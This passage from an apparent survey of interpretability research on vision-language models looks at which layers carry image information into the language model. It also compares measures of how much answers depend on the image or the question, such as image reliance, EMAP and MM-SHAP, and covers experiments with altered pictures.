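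Switching off a cross-attention layer also avoids a side effect of knockout in LLaVA, where blocking the image moves attention weight to the text. This shift matters a great deal in LLaVA's first layer.

### Removing the image from self-attention models

Palacios and colleagues used attention knockout and layer skipping on six LLaVA-style models. They averaged the scores on six benchmarks and rescaled them so that the intact model scored 1 and a model with no image in any layer scored 0.

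Removing the image from the first six layers left performance above 90% of normal. Performance fell to the level of guessing only when the image was removed from about half of the network. Skipping five layers at a time caused the largest losses around layer 8 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, layer 16 in the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping five layers at the beginning or end of the network did no harm.

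The layers that Palacios and colleagues call "intermediate" are at different relative depths in different models. Layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5 is a quarter of the way through its 32 layers, while layer 16 of the OneVision model is closer to the middle of its 36.

The models still need their early layers to process text, even though the image can bypass them. On text-only benchmarks, skipping just a few early layers reduced accuracy nearly to chance. One explanation is that these layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, a step that image tokens don't need.

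In the OneVision model, layers 6 to 12 prepare the image states before the model passes them to the text. LLaVA-1.5 showed no such stage. Knockout and layer skipping lowered its performance at the same layers, which suggests that those layers both process the image and pass it to the text.

Training experiments point to much the same region. Palacios and colleagues repeated LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning, which normally updates the whole language model, but updated only layers 6 to 16. This model reached 98.9% of the fully tuned model's performance, while tuning the other 21 layers, nearly twice as many, reached 93.7%. In the OneVision model, the figures were 100.4% for layers 8 to 25 and 98.0% for an equal number of outer layers. The small gap in OneVision shows that the outer layers can learn much of what is needed, so tuning the middle layers is preferable but not strictly necessary.

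### From a decodable answer to an output word

By the late layers, the model has usually determined the answer and is turning it into the right output. Palacios and colleagues showed this with photographs from seven classification datasets. Each question had ten lettered options, and they shuffled the letters between images, so "dog" might be A for one photograph and C for another.

Researchers examined the hidden state of the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer. For each photograph, they found the 30 photographs with the most similar states and calculated the share that belonged to the same class. The average share rose to about 0.9 at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 20 in the OneVision model and layer 16 in InternVL2. At these layers, photographs of dogs had similar states regardless of which answer letter stood for "dog". In later layers, the share fell below 0.4 as the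 states regrouped by answer letter.

A second experiment compared the answers that a linear probe and the logit lens extracted from the same states. The probe was trained separately for each layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state, as if the network ended there. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the probe matched the full model's accuracy from about layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5, 16 in InternVL2 and 20 in the OneVision model. The logit lens became accurate only in later layers.

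A simple classifier, or probe, could therefore find the answer before the model's output matrix could produce it. So if the logit lens fails to find "brown" at layer 12, the state may still contain the colour in a form that the output matrix can't use yet. A probe, however, can find an answer that the model doesn't use at that layer. In this case, skipping the early and middle layers for the image lowered accuracy, while skipping the late layers did not, which supports the probe's result.

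The researchers also replaced each picture with a caption and compared the states at the last token to see how these layers represent images. Questions that had similar states with images often had similar states with captions too. This agreement was strongest in intermediate layers, and instruction tuning increased it. The models seem to convert image information into a form they already used for text.

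### The layers that ViCA keeps

In Liu and colleagues' ViCA, the text attends to the image in only eight layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5: 0, 1, 7 to 11, and 14. The researchers chose them by measuring how much each layer's attention to the image changed the text states. If $h$ is a text token's state before that step and $h'$ its state afterwards, the measure is the cosine similarity

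$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

A low similarity means that the image changed the state's direction. Similarity was lowest in layers 0 and 1, then dipped again in the middle layers.

This shows where the states change but not whether the change affects the answer, so Liu and colleagues also blocked the text's attention to the image in selected layers of the trained model.

| Layers where text could attend to the image | Performance without retraining |
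|---|---|
| All 32 | 100% |
| The eight chosen layers | 93.5% |
| The other 24 layers | 63.0% |
| None | 46.2% |

The model scored 46.2% without the image, so the image accounts for the remaining 53.8 points. The eight chosen layers preserved 88% of that benefit, and the other 24 preserved 31%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so the two sets of layers must partly duplicate each other.

Retraining the model with only the eight layers raised its performance to 99.5%, and adding layer 16 raised it to 100.5%. These results show that eight or nine layers can be enough, but not that the original model relied on only those, because a retrained model can learn to gather all the necessary information in the layers it has.

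The choice of layers doesn't carry over to other sizes. In the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 40 layers, Liu and colleagues chose layers 0, 6, 8 to 10, 13, 14 and 16. In a 3-billion-parameter version with 32 layers, they chose 0, 1, 14, 15, 18, 19 and 21 to 23. Without retraining, the chosen layers kept 94.2% of the larger model's performance and 87.1% of the smaller one's.

### What happens in the earliest layers

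ViCA's middle layers agree well with the loss that Palacios and colleagues found around layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5. The two studies disagree about layers 0 and 1, which ViCA keeps but the image could apparently skip with little harm.

In one account, the early layers play a role in understanding the picture. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied attention knockout to four LLaVA models. They used about 5,500 GQA questions of six types, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and for each model analysed only the questions it answered correctly. They blocked three kinds of route at different layers: from the whole image to the question, from question-relevant objects to the question, and from the image or the question to the last position, where the answer appears.

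They concluded that information moves in a fixed order. In the lower layers, the question tokens take in general information from the whole image. In the middle layers, they take in information about the specific objects the question concerns. In the higher layers, the last position collects the combined result from the question tokens. For the question about the door and the bed, the model would first take in something like a bedroom scene, and then the door and the bed.

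Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, question whether the early layers transfer any content. Blocking the text's attention to the image in the first two layers (1 and 2 in their numbering, 0 and 1 in ViCA's) lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on GQA from 61.95 to 57.41. But they suspected that the image tokens were serving as an attention sink, which absorbs attention weight that a head doesn't need. Blocking the image tokens would then shift that weight to the text tokens and distort the text states.

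To test this, they kept the total weight on the image the same but moved all of it to one randomly chosen image token. For text token $i$, image tokens $V$ and chosen token $k$, the new weights are

$$A'_{ik} = \sum_{v \in V} A_{iv}, \qquad A'_{iv} = 0 \;\text{ for } v \neq k$$

Accuracy returned to 61.98, even though the text could no longer attend to the other 575 image tokens in those layers. Doing the same in layers 1 to 7 gave 61.51, compared with 57.18 when the image was simply blocked.

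Most of the damage came from the first layer, where the image tokens' value vectors are so different from those of the text that text tokens can't replace them as the sink. In layers 2 to 7, the system prompt (the fixed text before the image) could replace them with little loss. This would explain why ViCA's measure picked out the first layers, because moving a lot of attention weight changes the text states whether or not it adds any information about the photograph. The layers ViCA picked include layer 0 at all three model sizes.

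In the middle layers, the same test had the opposite result. Blocking the image lowered accuracy on GQA to 51.73, and moving the weight to one token lowered it further, to 49.42. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 gave an accuracy of 54.09, while masking the 10% with the least gave 61.93. In those layers, the model depends on information from particular parts of the image.

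The test shows that the early layers don't need detailed image information, but it is weaker evidence that they don't need general information. Self-attention in the image encoder mixes the patches, so even one random image token may contain a rough summary of the scene, which the question tokens could receive. To check this, a researcher could put the weight on an image token from a different photograph, or on an average over many photographs. Accuracy would still return to normal if the early layers need only a sink, but would stay low if they need some information about the actual scene.

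Attention weights aren't enough to establish which layers carry the image into the language model. Fan and colleagues found that in LLaVA's early layers the same image tokens get the most attention whatever the question, and that masking the top 10% of them in the first two layers changed almost nothing. *FlowMM* (2025), which describes a method for shrinking a model's stored keys and values, reports little attention between image and text in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It concludes that early layers process image and text separately, which agrees with the interventions in other models, but low attention doesn't prove it.

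### Models, tasks and methods

| Researchers | Model | Test | Layers that mattered most (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Skip five layers for the image | Around 8 |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Skip five layers for the image | Around 16 |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | Skip five layers for the image | Around 12 |
| Palacios and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | Keep cross-attention only in one range | 10 to 65 |
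| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-3B | Measure change in text states | 0–1, 14–15, 18–19, 21–23 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Measure change in text states | 0–1, 7–11, 14 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Measure change in text states | 0, 6, 8–10, 13–14, 16 |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Block attention, with a control for the sink | From about 8 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the choice of method explains most of the disagreement. Apart from the sink effect in the first layers, three different tests point to a region that starts around layer 7 or 8, though their agreement isn't perfect. When Fan and colleagues blocked layers 1 to 7, their model lost about a fifth of the image's benefit on GQA, if the no-image score that Palacios and colleagues measured applies to it. When Palacios and colleagues removed the image from six layers, the loss was less than a tenth, but this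 was an average over six benchmarks, and GQA may be more sensitive than the others.

Zhang and colleagues' early stage is also compatible with the finding that the image can skip the early layers. Suppose the information that the scene is a bedroom can pass from the image tokens to the text tokens at layer 3 or at layer 9. In normal use, it may pass at layer 3. If a researcher blocks that transfer, the image tokens are still available at layer 9, and the answer doesn't change. Removing the image from early layers can therefore show that the model doesn't need it there, but not that the model doesn't normally use it there.

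The layers that carry the image into the text also differ between models, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another, even within the same family. ViCA's three versions of LLaVA-1.5 share a design and a training recipe, and the researchers chose the layers in the same way for each. Leaving aside the first two layers, the text takes in the image between 22% and 44% of the way through the 7-billion-parameter model, but between 44% and 72% of the way through the smallest one. The main difference between these two is the language model, which is MobileLLaMA in the smallest version and Vicuna in the other two versions.

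The processing of image tokens provides a clearer example of how both model and task matter. Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the image tokens no longer took in information from one another inside the language model, and it kept 100.2% of its performance. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim and colleagues made the same change when they trained LLaVA-style models on Qwen2.5, and all of their scores fell:

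| Type of benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B: normal | Change | Qwen2.5-7B: normal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on vision | 39.3 | −14.4 | 45.0 | −4.2 |
| Printed text and charts | 27.4 | −16.7 | 31.8 | −4.2 |
| Knowledge | 67.5 | −2.9 | 71.7 | −1.9 |
| General | 65.9 | −15.7 | 68.5 | −1.5 |

The two Qwen models had the same training data and benchmarks, so the much larger losses in the smaller one must come from the language model. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 13% of its score on printed text and charts but only 2% on general benchmarks. Most of Liu and colleagues' nine benchmarks are general ones, and their own result is close to that 2% loss. On tasks that require giving an object's coordinates, the complete ViCA model kept only 74.8% of LLaVA's performance. That model also restricts which layers attend to the image, so the figure doesn't show which of the two changes caused the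 loss.

Answer length also matters, because a model can go back to the image for each new word it writes. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5 process the prompt normally but removed the image while it wrote the answer. Accuracy hardly changed on GQA, which has short answers (62.0 to 61.7), but the score on MM-Vet, which asks for longer ones, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. Removing the image from only layers 9 to 15 lowered the MM-Vet score to 28.3, while removing it from layers 1 to 8 raised the score to 33.8. Most of the layer results come from multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so they show little about how a model uses the image while it writes a long description.

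### Tracing objects and reducing hallucination

Knockout shows which routes a model needs, but not which components along those routes matter. To study this for object perception, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced fine-grained cross-modal causal tracing in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*. The framework separately measures the causal effects of self-attention, the feed-forward network and the complete hidden state for every image and text token in every layer of the language model.

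One study found that self-attention at the last token in the middle layers is critical for combining image and text information. The feed-forward networks go through three stages as they store and pass on information about objects.

The role of the last token seems to conflict with the order Zhang and colleagues described, in which the image first reaches the question tokens and the last position collects the result only in the higher layers. It agrees better with Kim, Kang and colleagues' head-attribution experiments on LLaVA-1.5, where image information went mainly to the final tokens of the prompt. The tasks may explain the difference. Kim, Kang and colleagues asked the model to name the main object in a photograph, which it can do without first working out which object the question is about. A question about whether the door is to the left of the bed requires the model to match two words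 to two places in the picture, and the tokens of those words are a natural place to do it. Running both kinds of question through the same model with the same method would test this explanation.

Li, Ye and colleagues used their results to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes something that isn't in the picture. Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection, requires no training. It changes the model's internal states while the model runs, at the components and layers that the tracing identified, to strengthen the flow of object information. They report consistent improvements on five benchmarks across several models, without slowing the models down or harming their other abilities.

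The improvement is evidence that these states influence the model's output about objects. It is weaker evidence that hallucinations arise because too little information gets through in those layers, since a stronger signal could also help if the fault lay elsewhere. Injecting states from a different photograph at the same places would show how much of the improvement depends on the actual image.

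In Llama 3.2 Vision, a researcher could try something similar by multiplying the gates in the middle layers by, say, 1.2. This would be cruder than injecting chosen states, because it would strengthen everything those cross-attention layers add, including anything unrelated to the object in question. But it needs only one number per layer, and repeating it with the outer layers would show whether the layers Palacios and colleagues found sufficient are also the ones where a stronger image signal reduces errors.

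## How much of an answer comes from the image and how much from the question

BLIP may correctly answer "brown" to "What colour is the cow?" without using the photograph. Many cows are brown, and a model trained on thousands of such questions can learn to answer "brown" whenever it is asked a cow's colour. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, report that even giving the single most common answer to every question scores 23.4% on VQA 2.0.

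### Datasets built to defeat guessing

Hessel and Lee write that a method from 2016 "broke" an early VQA challenge by performing well while ignoring the image. VQA 2.0, from 2017, pairs most questions with two similar photographs that require different answers. If one photograph shows a brown cow and the other a white one, a model that always answers "brown" gets only one right. GQA and NLVR2, both from 2019, were also balanced to keep models from doing well using only the image or only the text.

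Balancing a dataset limits how much a model gains from guessing, but some answers remain easy to guess. Text-only models scored 44.3% on VQA 2.0 and 41.1% on GQA, according to figures that Hessel and Lee cite.

Later benchmarks make it harder to answer without the image. Palacios and colleagues describe MMStar as keeping only questions that need the image, and MMMU-Pro as a version of the college-level test MMMU without the questions that a model can answer from text alone. NaturalBench groups questions with pairs of photographs that need opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. A model without access to the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it can't earn credit.

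### Scores without the image

Palacios and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks on their self-attention models twice, once normally and once with the image removed from the prompt. From the two scores they calculate a model's image reliance on a benchmark:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

On VQA 2.0, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 82.0 with the image and 40.4 without it, so its image reliance is (82.0 − 40.4) / 82.0, or 0.51. The table gives the same calculation for other benchmarks.

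| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B: with image | Without | OneVision-8B: with image | Without | Image reliance of OneVision-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 76.6 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 40.4 | 0.51 |
| GQA | 61.9 | 39.1 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 0.43 |
| ScienceQA | 67.8 | 64.3 | 98.8 | 73.3 | 0.26 |
| MMMU | 35.7 | 31.5 | 55.6 | 45.1 | 0.19 |
| MMMU-Pro | 18.1 | 14.6 | 36.6 | 25.9 | 0.29 |
| MMStar | 33.7 | 24.2 | 68.1 | 31.8 | 0.53 |
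| CountBench | 45.6 | 2.4 | 85.3 | 9.4 | 0.89 |
| NaturalBench | 14.4 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

LLaVA-1.5 loses only 3.5 points on ScienceQA when the image is missing, so its score there is very weak evidence of how well it understands images. OneVision loses 25.5 points on the same questions, so image reliance depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Palacios and colleagues average each benchmark's image reliance over four models. On benchmarks with higher image reliance, tuning a model's middle layers instead of its outer ones tended to improve scores more, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

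Removing the image lowered OneVision's score by 41.6 points, so the image must have made the difference for at least that much of its score. The other 40.4 points could have come from either input, so an image reliance of 0.51 doesn't mean that 51% of the right answers came from the image. Asked the colour of a yellow banana, for example, the model might answer "yellow" because it detected the colour, even though it would have guessed "yellow" without the image.

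The measure also depends on how easy guessing is. If a model answers every yes-or-no question correctly with the image and half of them correctly without it, its image reliance is 0.5, even though it does no better than chance without the image. On NaturalBench, any model that scores above zero with the image and zero without it has an image reliance of 1. LLaVA-1.5 and OneVision both get 1.00, although OneVision answers twice as many groups correctly.

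Formatting errors can make image reliance meaningless as a measure. Cambrian-8B scored 33.7 on CV-Bench without the image but only 8.5 with the image, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Its image reliance would be about −3, and Palacios and colleagues left this result out of their averages.

These results include no scores for Llama 3.2 Vision without the image, so they don't show whether a model with cross-attention relies on the image more or less than the other models do.

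### Removing one input to predict the other

An answer to a question is always text, so removing the image tests only how much the text output depends on the image. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) also tests how much predictions about the image depend on the text. It uses models trained to predict hidden words in a caption and hidden regions of the photograph it describes.

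In the word test, the model had to fill in a missing phrase, such as "girl" in a caption about a tennis player. The researchers gave it the complete image, the image without the regions that show the girl, or no image information. They replaced each removed region with the average region vector, which kept the input realistic but uninformative. In the region test, the model had to predict what kind of object a hidden region contained, given the full caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no caption. The data came from 1,000 photographs with five captions each, and people had linked phrases in the captions to objects in the photographs.

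Frank and colleagues compared five models initialised and trained in the same way. LXMERT and ViLBERT have separate streams joined by co-attention. VisualBERT, VL-BERT and UNITER process image and text as one sequence with self-attention. Removing the image made the models up to 25% worse at filling in missing words. Removing the whole caption increased their error in predicting image regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the phrase that matched the region increased it by 0.5% to 3%.

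The percentages come from different measures of error, so they aren't exactly comparable. The first result is also supported by a test of a text-only model. BERT, after further training on captions, had a loss of 5.39 bits on the hidden words. The five models generally did better than this with the image and worse without it. They had learned to rely on the image for words that a text-only model could partly predict from the caption.

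Removing only the matching object reduced performance much less than removing the whole image. This is partly because the image regions overlap, so a neighbouring region may still show part of the object. Removing regions with a smaller overlap as well reduced performance further.

Frank and colleagues investigated why the caption helped so little with regions. They changed the training objective, the starting weights, the order of training and the amount of overlap hidden during training, but the asymmetry remained. They then examined the labels. An object detector had supplied the training targets for the regions, and its first choice matched the human label in only 38% of the examples they could check. They suspect that the models never learned to use the text for this task because a caption that mentions a girl is of little use for predicting a label that is often wrong. Testing the models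 against correct labels didn't change the result, as one would expect if the cause lies in training.

### Did separate streams make a difference?

Frank and colleagues describe all five models in this experiment as behaving in much the same asymmetric way, although removing the image affected VisualBERT least and ViLBERT most. In their paper on BLIP's attention heads, Golovanevsky and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that self-attention models are less sensitive to a missing image than models with cross-attention. The results for VisualBERT and ViLBERT fit that claim, but these two models are the extremes among the five.

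Of all the models, ViLBERT used the caption most when predicting image regions and LXMERT used it least, although both have separate streams. LXMERT has five layers that process only the image, while ViLBERT has none. Frank and colleagues attribute the difference to these layers, which may be enough to identify a region without the text. How a model processes the image and text before combining them may therefore matter as much as the type of attention that combines them.

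BLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision have an even stronger asymmetry by design, because the question can't change their patch embeddings at all.

### Using both inputs without combining them

A model can use both the image and the question without relating one to the other. It might learn that brown photographs make "brown" more likely, and that questions about cows make "brown" more likely, and add the two effects. Hessel and Lee call such a model additive:

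$$f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

where $t$ is the text, $v$ the image and $f$ the score for an answer.

Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), finds the additive function closest to a trained model's scores. It runs the model on every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, then computes

$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

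The first term is the average score for the question over all images, and the second is the average score for the image over all questions. The last term subtracts the overall average, which the first two both include. If accuracy falls when $\hat{f}$ replaces $f$, the model was combining the inputs in a way that addition can't reproduce.

Take two photographs, one of a brown cow by a white barn and one of a white cow by a brown barn. Suppose a model answers questions about both correctly, with these differences between its scores for "brown" and "white":

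| Question | Brown cow, white barn | White cow, brown barn |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the cow? | 3 | −3 |
| What colour is the barn? | −3 | 3 |

Every row and every column averages 0, so $\hat{f}$ is 0 in all four cases. The additive version can't predict whether the answer is "brown" or "white", because that depends on both which object the question names and where each colour appears in the picture.

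Hessel and Lee applied the method to LXMERT. The model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. These additive scores are slightly below those of the text-only models (44.3% and 41.1%), though the test samples differ. This suggests that an image contributes little to VQA accuracy unless the model relates it to the question.

Hessel and Lee found a very different result on seven other tasks involving social media posts with pictures. The best models could all combine image and text, but making them additive hardly changed their accuracy on six tasks and lowered the score by 2.4 points on the seventh. LXMERT was the best model on some of these tasks, so a model with attention layers that join image and text doesn't necessarily use them to relate the two.

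EMAP measures how much a model's accuracy depends on interactions between the image and the question, not how much the model uses the image. If every question in a test set were "What colour is the cow?", an additive function could reproduce all the model's scores from the images alone. Accuracy wouldn't fall, even though every answer depended on the image. The result also depends on how the model handles mismatched inputs, such as a question about a cow paired with a picture of a kitchen. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a sample of 500 examples requires 250,000 runs.

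### Dividing the contribution between image and text

*MM-SHAP* (2022) introduces a measure that assigns each input a percentage. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the text tokens and image patches. The Shapley value $\phi_j$ of a token or patch is the average change in the model's output when it is added to a set of others, over all the orders in which they could be added. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of combinations. The text's share is then

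$$\text{T-SHAP} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

and the image gets the rest.

One of the models tested was ALBEF, a predecessor of BLIP that also joins image and text through cross-attention. On VALSE, a benchmark in which a model must tell correct captions from captions with a small error, ALBEF's average text share was 62.4% after fine-tuning for VQA and 56.0% after fine-tuning to find the object that a phrase describes. The same design can therefore rely more or less on text depending on what it was trained to do.

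The measure doesn't take accuracy into account. The VQA version of ALBEF classified every correct caption as wrong, yet it still received a text share. This is useful for studying a failing model, but because the formula uses absolute values, it counts patches that push the model towards a wrong answer in the same way as patches that help, and a large image share can come from either.

MM-SHAP also can't distinguish a model that combines image and text from one that only adds their separate contributions. Suppose there is just one text token and one image patch, and the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. If instead each raises the output by 0.5 regardless of the other, the Shapley values are also 0.5. The text share is 50% in both cases, although the model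 relates the two inputs only in the first. EMAP would distinguish the two cases, given a test set that varies both inputs.

### The dispute over text dominance

Several studies concluded that vision-language models rely mainly on text. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) found that pre-trained models tend to attend more to text than to images. In 2022, Salin and colleagues used probing to compare models before and after fine-tuning. According to a summary of that study by Golovanevsky and colleagues, the models relied heavily on what they had learned from text and struggled with the identity, size and number of objects.

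Golovanevsky and colleagues think their results on BLIP challenge the view that text dominates. Patching a single cross-attention head had an effect of up to 20% when they corrupted the image and up to 6% when they corrupted the question. They also cite as evidence that many of the same heads mattered in both cases. But this overlap shows only that both inputs affect the same heads, not how much each contributes to the answer.

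Probing and patching measure different things. Low probe accuracy on the number of objects suggests that the model represents that number poorly, but patching can have a large effect on the answer even in a model that represents most things poorly.

Patching cross-attention heads also favours the image, because the text supplies only the queries in BLIP's cross-attention. Most information about the question reaches later layers through the hidden states and self-attention, which this patching leaves corrupted. The 6% therefore measures how the question directs a head's attention to the image, but misses most of the question's other effects. Patching a self-attention head might give a different ratio.

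A model relies on a text prior when it gives the answer that usually goes with a certain wording, such as "yellow" for a question about the color of bananas. Golovanevsky and colleagues used balanced two-option questions, which leave little room for such priors, so their results can't show how strong the priors are in ordinary questions.

A fairer comparison would use the same questions and the same output for both inputs. Even then, it is unclear what removing the question should mean. A model can still guess the colour of a cow without the photograph, but the photograph alone doesn't indicate that the question is about a cow. This test will therefore nearly always make the question seem indispensable. Keeping both inputs and making them support different answers is more informative.

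### Pictures that contradict what a model has learned

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, altered pictures of objects that have a typical colour or size. They recoloured photographs, for instance turning a red strawberry blue, and combined pictures so that a fly looked bigger than a strawberry. Their dataset has 575 pairs of normal and altered pictures for colour and 877 for size.

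For each picture, the model is asked about either the object shown or most objects of that kind. If the picture shows a blue strawberry, the right answer is "blue" for the color of "this strawberry" and "red" for the color of "most strawberries". The model must therefore use the image for the first question and ignore it for the second.

| Model, colour questions | "This", normal picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", normal picture | "Most", altered picture |
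|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models described the altered strawberry almost as accurately as the normal one. Their main problem was the opposite of text dominance: the picture often overrode what they had learned about how most strawberries look. On questions about size, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell even further, from 96.6% with normal pictures to 23.2% with altered ones.

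The image probably has its strongest influence with these pictures, because each colour picture shows one object on a white background and the question names that object. In a crowded photograph where the strawberry is small or partly hidden, the model might answer "red" from its knowledge of strawberries. The high scores for "most" with normal pictures don't show whether the answer came from the image or from the model's knowledge, because both lead to the right answer.

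The researchers also used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the layers. When they showed LLaVA-NeXT an altered picture and asked about "most" objects, the learned colour became more likely in the middle to late layers, then the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. They describe this as a general shift from learned knowledge to visual evidence. But the more probable of the two answers changed at least once in only 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. The late change also doesn't prove that the image information arrived late, because the logit lens can miss a colour that a state already contains.

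To test whether they could control the balance, Golovanevsky and colleagues built a steering vector for each layer $l$. They took the hidden state $h^l$ at the last text token for both questions about the same altered picture, and averaged the difference over $D$ examples:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^l_{i,\text{this}} - h^l_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding $S^l$ to the last token's state over several layers should make the model rely more on the picture, and subtracting it should make the model rely more on its learned knowledge. Averaged over the three models, adding it changed 92.5% of the targeted colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers to match the picture. Subtracting it was less effective, restoring the learned colour in 46% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, and the learned size in 28% to 52%.

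In these experiments, how much a model relied on the image or the text changed with one word of the question and with a vector added to a few layers, so it is not a fixed property of the model. But all three models process image and text as a single sequence, so the results may not apply to cross-attention.

Llama 3.2 Vision would allow a more direct test. With every gate closed, the model has only its learned knowledge and should answer "red" to both questions about the blue strawberry. A researcher could then open the gates one layer at a time, starting from the first, and record when "blue" becomes more likely than "red". If this happens several layers earlier for "this strawberry" than for "most strawberries", the wording of the question must affect how much image information is needed to change the answer.
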